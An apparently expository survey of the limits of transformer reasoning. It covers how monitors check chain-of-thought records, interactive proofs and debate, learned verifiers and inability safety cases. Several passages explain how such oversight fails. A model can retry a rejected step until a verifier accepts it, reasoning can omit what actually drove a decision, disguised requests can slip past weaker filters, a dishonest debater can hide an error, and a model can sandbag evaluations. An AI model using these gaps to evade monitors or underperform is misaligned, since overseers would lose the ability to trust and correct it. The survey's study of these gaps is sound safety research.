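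*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to transformers. It treats reasoning as a path through a graph whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose edges are valid inferences. A TC0 circuit can check a proposed path by testing all its edges in parallel and combining the results with one AND gate. If an inference may need several premises, constructing a path is as hard as any problem in P, so no TC0 circuit can do it unless TC0 = P.

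If every inference has only one premise, constructing a path is ordinary path-finding in a directed graph, which is probably outside TC0 as well. Path-finding is in TC1, because joining shorter paths into longer ones takes only about $\log n$ rounds, as in the looped transformer described earlier, and TC1 circuits are deep enough for that. Feng and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that it is outside TC1 under a standard conjecture.

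### Checking a list of swaps

Suppose a model works through the earlier list of five swaps and makes a slip in the third row:

| Swap | Order the model writes | Follows from the row above? |
|---|---|---|
| places 2 and 5 | A E C D B | yes |
| places 1 and 3 | C E A D B | yes |
| places 3 and 4 | C E D B A | no, it should be C E D A B |
| places 1 and 5 | A E D B C | yes |
| places 2 and 4 | A B D E C | yes |

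The final order is wrong, but only one row fails the test, because the later rows follow correctly from the mistake. To test a row, the monitor needs that row, the one before it and the swap between them. No test depends on the result of another, so the monitor can run them all in parallel. If each order is a single token, about three layers are enough:

1. In the first layer, each row's position works out its number $k$ in the list.
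2. In the second layer, one attention head fetches the previous row and another fetches the $k$-th swap. The feed-forward network looks up this combination among the $120 \times 10 \times 120 = 144{,}000$ possible ones and raises a flag if the new order is wrong.
3. In the third layer, the last position looks for a flag anywhere in the record.

The monitor must also check that the last row matches the model's stated answer. Checking a list of a million swaps takes more positions than checking a short one, but no more layers.

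Fetching the right swap is the difficult step. With Merrill and Sabharwal's layer-norm hash, the score for matching 1,000 with 1,001 is only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ below the score for an exact match. Hard attention would still pick the right swap, but softmax attention at ordinary precision could not distinguish the two scores. The record can avoid this problem by giving each swap and its row the same label, as with Kraus and colleagues' signposts, so that the monitor can match labels instead of comparing nearly equal numbers.

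*Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) gives another example of how local the relation between a problem and its record can be. It studies circuits of constant depth whose gates have at most two inputs, so each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Such a circuit can take any list of intermediate orders that begins and ends at the starting order, and output the rearrangement between each neighbouring pair. Its possible outputs are exactly the lists of rearrangements that return the objects to their starting order. No circuit of this kind can generate exactly the strings with mostly 1s, even though deciding whether a string has mostly 1s is easier than computing the final order of five objects (if TC0 ≠ NC1). The difficulty of solving a problem therefore does not determine how locally its solutions can be checked.

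### Records of any computation

The same method works for any Turing machine, using an idea from the Cook–Levin theorem. A grid records the machine's run, with each row showing the whole tape at one step and the internal state marked at the head's position. A run of 1,000 steps gives a grid of about a million cells. As Beyersdorff and colleagues explain, two consecutive rows can differ in only three symbols, around the head. An AC0 circuit can therefore check every small neighbourhood of cells against the machine's rules in parallel and combine the results with an AND gate.

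A chain of thought can be much shorter than this grid and still be checkable in one pass. If a monitor has the model's weights and reads the finished text, it computes, at every position, the token the model would have written next. A few extra layers can compare these predictions with the actual tokens. This check takes one parallel pass however long the chain is, even though longer chains provably solve more problems.

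The argument assumes that the model always writes its most probable token. If the model samples tokens at random, the monitor can only confirm that each one was reasonably probable. In either case, the check shows that the model tends to produce such text, which may contain mistakes. To check whether the steps are correct, the monitor needs a rule for what counts as a valid step. The swap problem and Turing machines have such rules, but most reasoning in ordinary language doesn't.

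### One wrong step among many

A monitor may detect a wrong step and still lose that information before it outputs a verdict. If the last position attends equally to all $n$ rows of the record, a flag on one row contributes only $1/n$, which rounds to zero at constant precision once the record is long enough.

Sharper attention solves the problem. If a flagged row gets a score of $c$ and every other row gets 0, softmax gives a single flagged row the weight

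$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c} + n - 1}.$$

For 100,000 rows, this weight is about 18% when $c = 10$ and 99.98% when $c = 20$. To keep the weight above one half, the score only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$, and a score of 20 is enough for up to about 485 million rows. If no row has a flag, all the values are zero, so the output is zero.

Suitable weights therefore exist even for very long records, but training may not find them. A monitor that has learned to score a transcript as a whole behaves more like uniform attention and could miss a single bad step. Developers can test for this by inserting one error into longer and longer records and measuring how often the monitor catches it.

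False alarms also add up. A monitor that wrongly flags one correct step in a thousand will flag about 63% of flawless 1,000-step records if its errors are independent.

### Gaps, motives and undecidable questions

Real reasoning often skips steps. If a model writes the order only after every 1,000 swaps, the monitor has to combine each group of 1,000 swaps itself, and a network with 60 layers could have enough depth for that. But if the gaps grow with the length of the list, the monitor faces the original problem again. It could fill the gaps by writing its own chain of thought, but that takes extra time and the monitor could make mistakes in it.

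A valid record shows that the answer is correct regardless of how the model found it, so people can accept an answer from a model they do not trust. For the same reason, the record is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did. In experiments by Bürger and colleagues, a patient's sex changed the diagnosis without appearing in the written reasoning. A monitor could find every written step medically sound and still miss that influence.

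Questions about intent are harder to divide into local tests. For example, each edit to a program may be reasonable on its own while the edits together open a security hole. A monitor that only tests each edit separately will approve them all. To catch the problem, it needs a description of the harmful result and a way to check the whole program for it.

For some properties, no general check is possible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no program can correctly decide whether every program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, if a monitor could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, it could also tell whether any program that deletes nothing ever finishes. It could add an instruction to delete a file after the program finishes, then check whether the modified program ever deletes one. But Turing proved in 1936 that no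 program can decide in general whether other programs finish.

Rice's theorem applies to all programs, so a larger monitor or a longer chain of thought does not get around it. But a monitor does not have to be right about every program. It can reject any code it cannot show is safe, or require the model to supply a proof with the code. It can also check only what the code does in its first million steps, which is decidable.

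Another limit is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with less computing power than the model it protects can miss harmful requests disguised so that only the model can decode them.

### Interactive proofs

A weak monitor can check much more if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it does not trust, choosing some of its questions at random. The verifier should accept a true claim, and it should reject a false one with high probability whatever the prover answers.

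In 2007, Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues showed that constant-depth verifiers are enough for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains P and is probably much larger. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes the 2007 result and notes that the verifier may still use polynomially many processors and exchange long messages.

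Constant depth is enough because the verifier can leave most of its work to the prover. In many protocols, the verifier only sends random bits during the conversation and does all its calculations at the end. The prover can do those calculations instead and send a complete record, which the verifier checks locally, as with the swap list. The 2007 construction needs further techniques to make the checking circuit as simple as possible.

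The result assumes a prover that can solve the problem, which for the hardest problems in PSPACE would probably take exponential time. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a protocol in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time. The protocol applies to circuits that a simple rule can describe. For an input of length $n$ and a circuit of size $S$ and depth $d$, the verifier's running time is $n$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $\log S$. A false claim passes with probability at most one half, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and 20 independent repetitions reduce this probability to less than one in a million.

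The protocol saves the verifier the most work when a computation is wide and shallow. If most steps must happen one after another, $d$ is nearly as large as the total number of steps, and the verifier may save no work. Tasks that need a long chain of thought involve this kind of sequential computation.

### Debate

Standard interactive proofs require a precise mathematical description of the computation. People's judgements about whether a contract is fair have no such description. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. They explain that the best-known results about interactive proofs fail when the computation consults an oracle.

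Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 partly for this reason. Two models defend opposite answers before a judge, who can in theory decide any problem in PSPACE this way, even with an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds two requirements that make the idea more practical. The honest model should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements should stay the same however long the computation is. For a legal contract, a person would then read a fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

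Two models could debate the result of a million swaps. Model A claims a final order and model B disputes it. A then states the order at the halfway point, and B says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with the half B chose. After 20 rounds only one swap is left, and the judge checks A's claim about it. If A's final order was wrong, B can always choose a half that contains an error, because B can work out the true order at any point. If A was right and answers honestly throughout, its claim about the last swap will be correct whatever B chooses.

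Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended their results to human judgements that vary at random, and formalised the main theorem for that case in the proof assistant Lean. But the guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold for real models. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi, the two models must be equally capable and have an incentive to debate properly, and one of them must be truthful. Truthfulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

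In the swap debate, B can find the error because it can recompute any part of the list. Refuting a lie can be very hard in an informal argument with 1,000 steps, because B might know that the conclusion is false without being able to tell which step fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and a dishonest debater can create it on purpose. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which is designed to avoid the problem.

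### One prover and an oracle

Chen, Kalai and Xi ask when a single prover is enough. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof system can handle all computations that use an oracle. The result of such a computation may depend on every answer from the oracle being correct, in which case the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore study two kinds of computation in which the verifier can check far fewer answers.

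| Condition | Oracle questions the verifier asks | Provers that cannot cheat it |
|---|---|---|
| The result stays the same if a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers is wrong | about $d/\varepsilon$, where later questions depend on earlier answers through $d$ levels | all provers |
| The result stays the same if a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers is wrong | about $1/\varepsilon$ | provers limited to polynomial time |
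| The oracle is a polynomial of low degree | 1 | provers limited to polynomial time |

Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on 10,000 human judgements and stays the same if up to 1% of them are wrong. A dishonest prover has to misreport more than 100 judgements to change the verdict. If the verifier checks 500 at random, the chance that it misses every false one is less than 0.7%. The full protocols must also establish that the prover asked the right questions, which is harder when one question depends on the answer to another.

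One random question will probably expose a false version of a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point. A standard procedure can turn any database into such a polynomial. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that this could be a first step towards oracles that simple machine-learning models can learn, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

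They consider it natural to assume that a result still holds if a few answers are wrong, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer would mean little. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This helps with random mistakes, but many safety questions depend on a single harmful item. If five people judge each of a contract's 10,000 sentences and one sentence is harmful, changing three of the 50,000 judgements is enough to get the contract approved. In the swap problem, too, replacing any one swap with a different one changes the final order. For tasks like these, the verifier still needs a second model to point to the error, or a complete record it can check in full.

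### Learning to check from examples

Developers usually train monitors on examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Balcan and colleagues study how many examples this training requires. In their framework, a verifier reads a problem and the steps so far and decides whether the latest step is valid. It checks each step in turn and reports the first one it rejects.

Their simplest kind of verifier learns from solutions in which someone has marked the first faulty step. Let $H$ be the set of candidate verifiers, and assume that it contains a perfect one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training examples will have an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on new ones, provided that the number of examples is at least

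$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If 1,000 bits are enough to describe each candidate, there are at most $2^{1000}$ of them. Setting both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to 1% then gives about 70,000 examples.

The guarantee covers only solutions that resemble the training examples, and it can fail when a model responds to the verifier's feedback. A model that learns which step the verifier rejected can change that step and try again until a solution passes. If the verifier accepts 1% of faulty solutions and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one of 100 faulty attempts. The chance could be higher because the revised solutions may not resemble the training examples.

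Balcan and colleagues therefore define trustable verifiers, which must reject every faulty solution to most problems, wherever the solution comes from. The amount of training data needed depends on how many correct solutions a problem has. If there are only a few, and the training data includes them all for each problem, the formula above still applies, with problems in place of examples. The learner creates its own faulty examples by following a correct solution partway and then taking a wrong step. A verifier trained this way also rejects valid solutions that its source of correct solutions would never have produced.

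If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, $|H|$, rather than to its logarithm. Suppose each candidate rejects only one group of solutions, a different group for each candidate, and only one candidate is right. A correct example shows only that its own group is acceptable. To accept at least half of the correct solutions, the learner has to accept some groups it has not seen, and one of those may be the group it should reject. With $2^{1000}$ candidates, no realistic amount of data would be enough.

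Some sets of candidates are much easier to handle. Suppose there are $n$ possible rules of inference and the learner must find out which are valid. There are $2^n$ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to $n$. The learner can accept only the rules it has seen in correct solutions. It will reject some valid reasoning at first, but it will never accept a faulty solution.

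All these guarantees assume that some candidate is a perfect verifier. If the candidates are transformers that answer in one pass, this assumption can hold for complete swap records, but it fails for records with arbitrarily long gaps unless TC0 = NC1. More training data would not help, because the limit is on what these transformers can express.

Experiments suggest that models can often judge answers better than they can produce them. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model verifiers improved results on specific tasks, especially when the verifiers judged each step. Feng and colleagues trained three models with one to two billion parameters on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier responses, and the last response served as the reference for training. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage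 points across three benchmarks, and the gap between the models' ability to judge answers and their ability to generate them shrank by 26–40%.

These results concern small models and the correctness of final answers. They do not measure how reliably a strong monitor finds one wrong step in a long record, or an error that another model has tried to hide.

### Proof checkers

Lean and similar proof assistants check reasoning with a small, ordinary program called the kernel instead of a trained network. A person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the kernel checks every inference. It can run for as many steps as it needs, so it doesn't have the depth limits of a forward pass. It can also carry out calculations that the proof leaves out. For example, a Lean proof about the final order after a million swaps could rely on the kernel to compute that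 order.

Barring software bugs, the kernel checks long proofs as reliably as short ones and rejects a model's invalid arguments, however plausible. Its main restriction, as Balcan and colleagues point out, is that it accepts only formal language. They wrote in 2025 that language models were not good enough to solve complex problems formally and that translating even the problem statement into formal language could be hard. Models have since improved a great deal, and Claude's Lean check of the 3SUM results is one example.

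Translating what people mean into a formal specification remains a weak point for safety. Lean can confirm that a program satisfies the specification, but not that the specification rules out everything people would consider harmful. Someone still has to compare the specification with what people meant, and if a transformer does this, Lean's kernel cannot check its judgment.

However, a monitor that can run code can check a serial calculation without doing it in its own forward pass. It can run a short program on the list of swaps and compare the output with the model's answer, even if the model wrote down none of the steps.

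## How well have limit theorems predicted what models fail at?

Between 2023 and 2025, four papers used theorems or experiments to argue that language models would keep failing at certain kinds of tasks. The performance of later models gives some idea of how far to trust such arguments as forecasts. The papers mostly described the models of their time accurately, but their broader predictions have held up poorly. A 2026 theorem about how many different texts a transformer can produce has held up better, at least on the main quantity it predicts.

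### Errors that compound

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that take many steps, each depending on earlier ones: multiplying numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without using two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it became almost perfect on the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, and training it on written steps did not fix this.

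"Faith and Fate" concluded that the models it tested were matching fragments of problems from their training data instead of learning the procedure. When a trained model got the right answer to a four-digit by two-digit multiplication, its written steps still contained a mistake 82% of the time.

They also gave a mathematical argument. Suppose a model goes wrong at each step with probability $\epsilon$, and a wrong intermediate result turns back into the right one with probability at most $c$. The probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps then satisfies

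$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

so the upper bound falls exponentially towards $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.1%, the model is right at most 39% of the time after 100 steps, and at most about 9% in the long run.

Dziri and colleagues note that this argument applies to any imperfect method, and that transformers can express all the tasks they tested. As a forecast, it therefore depends on the error rate staying about the same, but the rate fell. In the filler-token experiments described earlier, GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy without writing any steps.

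The idea that errors accumulate has held up better. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returned to the task of choosing numbers from a list and gave newer models the algorithm in the prompt. Their accuracy still fell as the lists got longer, following the curve expected from small random errors.

### Composing facts

In early 2024, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou argued in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that transformers have an inherent weakness at composing functions. For example, a prompt might list everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ask for the profession of John's mother. If each list has $n$ entries, a single attention layer with $H$ heads of dimension $d$ and $p$ bits per number cannot always answer correctly when

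$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

In the proof, one person, Faye, holds the list of professions and another, Xavier, has to answer the question. Each head computes a weighted average, so Faye can summarise her list's contribution to it with $d$ numbers for the weighted sum and one for the total weight. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, her message is $H(d+1)p$ bits long. Distinguishing all $n^n$ possible lists takes $n \log_2 n$ bits. If Faye's message is shorter than that, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them if the question concerns an entry where they differ.

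For a layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the limit applies to lists of more than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries chosen at random, the layer is wrong at least 17% of the time.

Real models have dozens of layers, and Chen and colleagues' extension of the theorem to several layers applies only to impossibly long prompts. Peng and colleagues nevertheless presented failures by complete models as signs of the same weakness. They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard that Jan's birthday is one year after Nancy's and that Nancy is seven years older than John, then asked for the age difference between Jan and John. None gave the right answer, six years. The theorem cannot explain this failure, because the prompt involved only three people. Qwen-2.5-32B, released later in 2024, solved most multi-step school mathematics problems in Kurtulush's tests when it wrote out its reasoning.

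The paper also proves that a single layer may need about one written step for each repeated application of a function. A person would write about that many steps anyway, so this is a minor obstacle.

For networks with several layers, Peng and colleagues showed that a single pass cannot evaluate every circuit described in a prompt unless LOGSPACE = P. They thought this explained much of the failure reported in *Faith and Fate*. It is a poor explanation for the failures at multiplication, though, because evaluating arbitrary circuits is much harder than multiplying two numbers, which TC0 circuits can do. They are more careful in their paper's discussion, calling such complexity results "mere warnings" that apply only above some unknown size.

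### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that they could make larger. The paper contains no theorem. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $N$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, $N$ actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

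The models solved small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. They also began to write less reasoning near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design. The researchers had counted models as failing some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for three people can carry at most five pairs across under these rules, and the Apple tests included six or more. Large Hanoi puzzles also ran into the output limit of 64,000 tokens, which at ten tokens per move is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. When Lawsen asked for a program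 that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, in a small number of trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most failures happened long before the models reached the output limit. In the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. The models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. So the objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct, but neither those puzzles nor the output limit explains most of the failures.

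Accumulated errors explain more of the failures. Each extra disk doubles the length of the Hanoi solution, so a constant error rate per move produces what looks like a sudden collapse. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, its chance of a perfect solution is 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* tested a version of Hanoi in which the model received a simple rule for every move, and again attributed the failures to small random errors. Such errors cannot explain all the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the early failures in River Crossing reflect a lack of similar examples in the training data.

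Five months after the Apple paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reported a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used a separate model call for each move and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. For every move, it kept collecting votes until one answer was ahead by $k$. If each vote is independently right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

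$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing every move without an error, and requiring a lead of four raises this to about 99%. Voting therefore lowers the error rate per move, which was assumed to be fixed when long tasks looked hopeless. This does not show that one model could write the whole solution by itself, because the designers had already divided the task into single moves.

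### Tasks that take too long

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make the most sweeping claim. They calculate that a transformer with vectors of $d$ entries performs about $N^2 d$ operations on a prompt of $N$ tokens, whatever the prompt asks. They conclude that the transformer will "unavoidably hallucinate" on any task of size $n < N$ that takes time $O(n^3)$ or more, and that one model cannot check another's work on such tasks.

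The calculation covers a single forward pass, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens performs 10,000 passes. One of their examples is listing all strings of length $k$, which takes exponentially many steps, but a model that did this would also write exponentially many tokens, each with its own pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any problem in P, including those that take cubic time.

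Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit, because each pass still does the same amount of computation and models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The point about tokens is fair, since a cubic algorithm for 1,000 items takes about a billion steps, which no model will write out. But a model can write a short program that performs those steps, and Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model.

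The paper also does not prove lower bounds for its examples. An $O(n^3)$ algorithm only shows that a task takes at most cubic time. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more time, but not that matrix multiplication or any of the paper's other examples do. Even if a task does take $n^3$ operations, one pass performs enough operations whenever $n$ is at most $d$, which is often several thousand. The pass may still fail because it has too few sequential steps, but the paper's argument does not consider depth.

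The claim about checking is false for one of the paper's own examples, matrix multiplication. In 1977 Freivalds published a method for checking whether $C$ is the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ by picking a random vector $x$ of 0s and 1s and comparing $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications and catches a wrong product at least half the time. Repeating it twenty times with independent random vectors reduces the chance of missing a wrong product to less than one in a million.

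Sikka and Sikka's main example of checking is confirming that a route through several cities is the shortest possible. This is probably hard in general for any computer, not just for language models. For 20 cities, they count about $10^{17}$ routes, but an exact algorithm from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps. By their measurement, a small Llama model performs 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt.

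### The results of 2026

The paper's examples of cubic tasks included matrix multiplication and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points. AI models have since helped to find faster algorithms for both, including Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm for shortest paths, described earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Matrix multiplication algorithms faster than $n^3$ had existed since 1969, but the best exponent before these results was about 2.37.

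Models also improved quickly on mathematics problems with known answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI maintains. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the month *Hallucination Stations* came out. The new algorithms are arguably stronger evidence, because their proofs could not have been in the training data.

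| Argument | What it established | Broader forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues | Accuracy decays with length if the error rate per step is fixed | Transformers suit tasks with few steps | Wrong about how long tasks could get, right that errors accumulate |
| Peng and colleagues | One layer cannot reliably compose functions over long lists | Language models will be unreliable at composition | Wrong for problems of ordinary size |
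| Shojaee and colleagues | Models from early 2025 failed above certain puzzle sizes | There may be a fundamental barrier to general reasoning | No sign of a general barrier |
| Sikka and Sikka | Some problems need more time than one pass takes | Models can neither do nor check cubic tasks | Wrong |

None of this contradicts a theorem. A model that solves a research problem writes a long text over many forward passes, so limits on one pass or one layer do not apply. A benchmark contains problems of fixed size, while most of the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Models can also use other programs, such as proof checkers.

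The theorems also concern worst cases, which may be rare. The time hierarchy theorem, for example, relies on a specially constructed problem that may never come up in practice. Some proofs that language models must hallucinate use a similar construction. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns against drawing practical conclusions from these proofs too quickly.

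### Counting a transformer's outputs

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) made a numerical forecast in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They considered soft prompts, which are vectors that experimenters can choose freely rather than take from the vocabulary. Suppose a prompt has $m$ vectors with $d$ entries each, every entry lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the network cannot distinguish values closer together than $\varepsilon$. Then it can distinguish at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ prompts.

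If the model always writes its most likely token, each prompt leads to only one output, so there cannot be more outputs than prompts. A vocabulary $V$ allows $|V|^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens. Some of them must therefore be out of reach when

$$n > \left(d\,\frac{\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\right) m.$$

Beyond this length, the bound on the share of sequences the model can reach shrinks by a factor of $|V|$ with each extra token. Random sampling doesn't help much, since a sequence that is unreachable in this sense has at most a 50% chance of appearing.

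For Pythia-160M, a small open model, $d$ is 768, the vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, $r$ is about 64 and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-10}$. The formula then gives a maximum of about 836 output tokens per prompt vector.

To test the prediction, Meyer and colleagues froze models' weights and adjusted one to five prompt vectors to try to make the model reproduce a chosen text. For each number of vectors, they found the text length at which half the attempts succeeded. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for passages from books and 0.995 for random tokens, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Success also fell sharply beyond this length, as predicted.

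The formula was less accurate about the slope of the line. Across seven models, it allowed 8 to 20 times as many tokens per vector as the models achieved on book passages. The factor fell to between 4.6 and 10.8 after the researchers accounted for real vectors filling only part of the available space and some tokens being much easier to produce than others. The abstract's figure of "less than 10" is slightly too favourable, because two of the seven models exceed it. Still, the formula predicted a measured limit to within about a factor of ten from a few properties of a model, far better than any of the four earlier arguments did.

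This limit matters mainly for soft prompts. An ordinary text prompt of $m$ tokens can take only $|V|^m$ forms, so prompts of that length cannot produce most longer texts. The same is true of any deterministic program.

Meyer and colleagues also apply their theory to copying. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% and then dropped abruptly at a length that differed between models. The formula above cannot explain this, because the string to be copied is already in the prompt, and a longer prompt raises the limit. The paper instead uses a second theorem, which needs a stronger assumption about precision and limits the number of outputs for prompts of any length. With the values for Pythia-160M, that limit takes effect only for strings of more than $10^{4000}$ tokens. The theorem is consistent with copying failures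 but did not predict where they happened, and poor length generalisation is a more likely cause.

Another limit depends on two numbers that developers often publish. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove that basic counting tasks become sharply harder when a model's vectors have fewer entries than its vocabulary has tokens. When the vectors have enough entries, each token can have its own direction, so averaging over a text keeps the counts separate. With fewer entries, the directions overlap and the counts interfere. Gemma-3-270M, for example, has far fewer entries (640) than tokens (262,144).

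## What can the limits say about dangerous capabilities?

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to do serious harm. An expressivity theorem could support this argument by ruling out an ability under every setting of a network's weights, but none so far does this for a realistic dangerous task. The poor record of earlier predictions is another reason for caution. The theory is more useful for deciding how to test a model.

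### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that developers can make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference).

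An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. Testers first list the ways the model, or someone using it, could cause the harm. They then design safe proxy tasks that the model would have to master before it could cause harm in those ways. For example, a model might have to break into the company's servers to steal another model's weights, so testers can check whether it can find flaws in a login system. The model must fail these tasks even after training on human demonstrations, and must keep failing them for as long as it is in use.

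A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. It may do much better with a different prompt, underperform deliberately, or be capable of a method that the demonstrations did not contain. A theorem showing that no possible weights allow the ability would settle these doubts, because neither prompting nor training could then produce it.

The theorem would not settle doubts about scaffolding, the software and methods that help a model use its abilities. Clymer and colleagues give chain of thought, which lets a model exceed the limits of a single forward pass, as an example of a scaffolding breakthrough. They also expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that developers will rely on these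 arguments mainly in early safety cases.

### What a theorem would need

To support an inability argument, a theorem would have to meet four conditions:

1. It concerns a formal task that anyone causing the harm would have to solve.
2. It proves a lower bound that applies to models and problems of realistic size.
3. The task is hard in the cases that an attacker would meet or choose, as well as in the worst case.
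4. The model has no tools and cannot take extra steps.

| Condition | Cyber-attack | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal task | only for particular kinds of flaw | yes, for simplified problems | none that captures success |
| Bound at realistic size | none known | none known | none known |
| Hard in relevant cases | no, one weak target is enough | often not, if a good plan will do | no, some people are easy to persuade |
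| No tools or extra steps | attackers use scanners and debuggers | planning software exists | each reply brings new forward passes |

Worst-case hardness offers little protection against cyber-attacks. By Rice's theorem, no program can find every security flaw in every other program, but an attacker needs only one flaw and can choose among many targets. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Cryptographers believe some problems, such as recovering a secret key, are hard in almost every case. But those beliefs rest on unproven assumptions, and an attacker can often avoid the encryption by exploiting a bug elsewhere.

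Persuasion does not meet the first condition, because whether a message persuades someone depends on that person, so success is not something a circuit could compute from the prompt. Researchers could replace the person with a simulated listener, but a lower bound would then apply to the simulation rather than to real people. Persuasion also does not obviously need long calculations, since a model can write a convincing message using patterns it learned in training.

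### Planning under uncertainty

Planning comes closest to meeting the conditions because it has a standard formal definition. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states and the actions available in each. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to each state $s'$ with a known probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The highest expected total reward with $t$ steps left is

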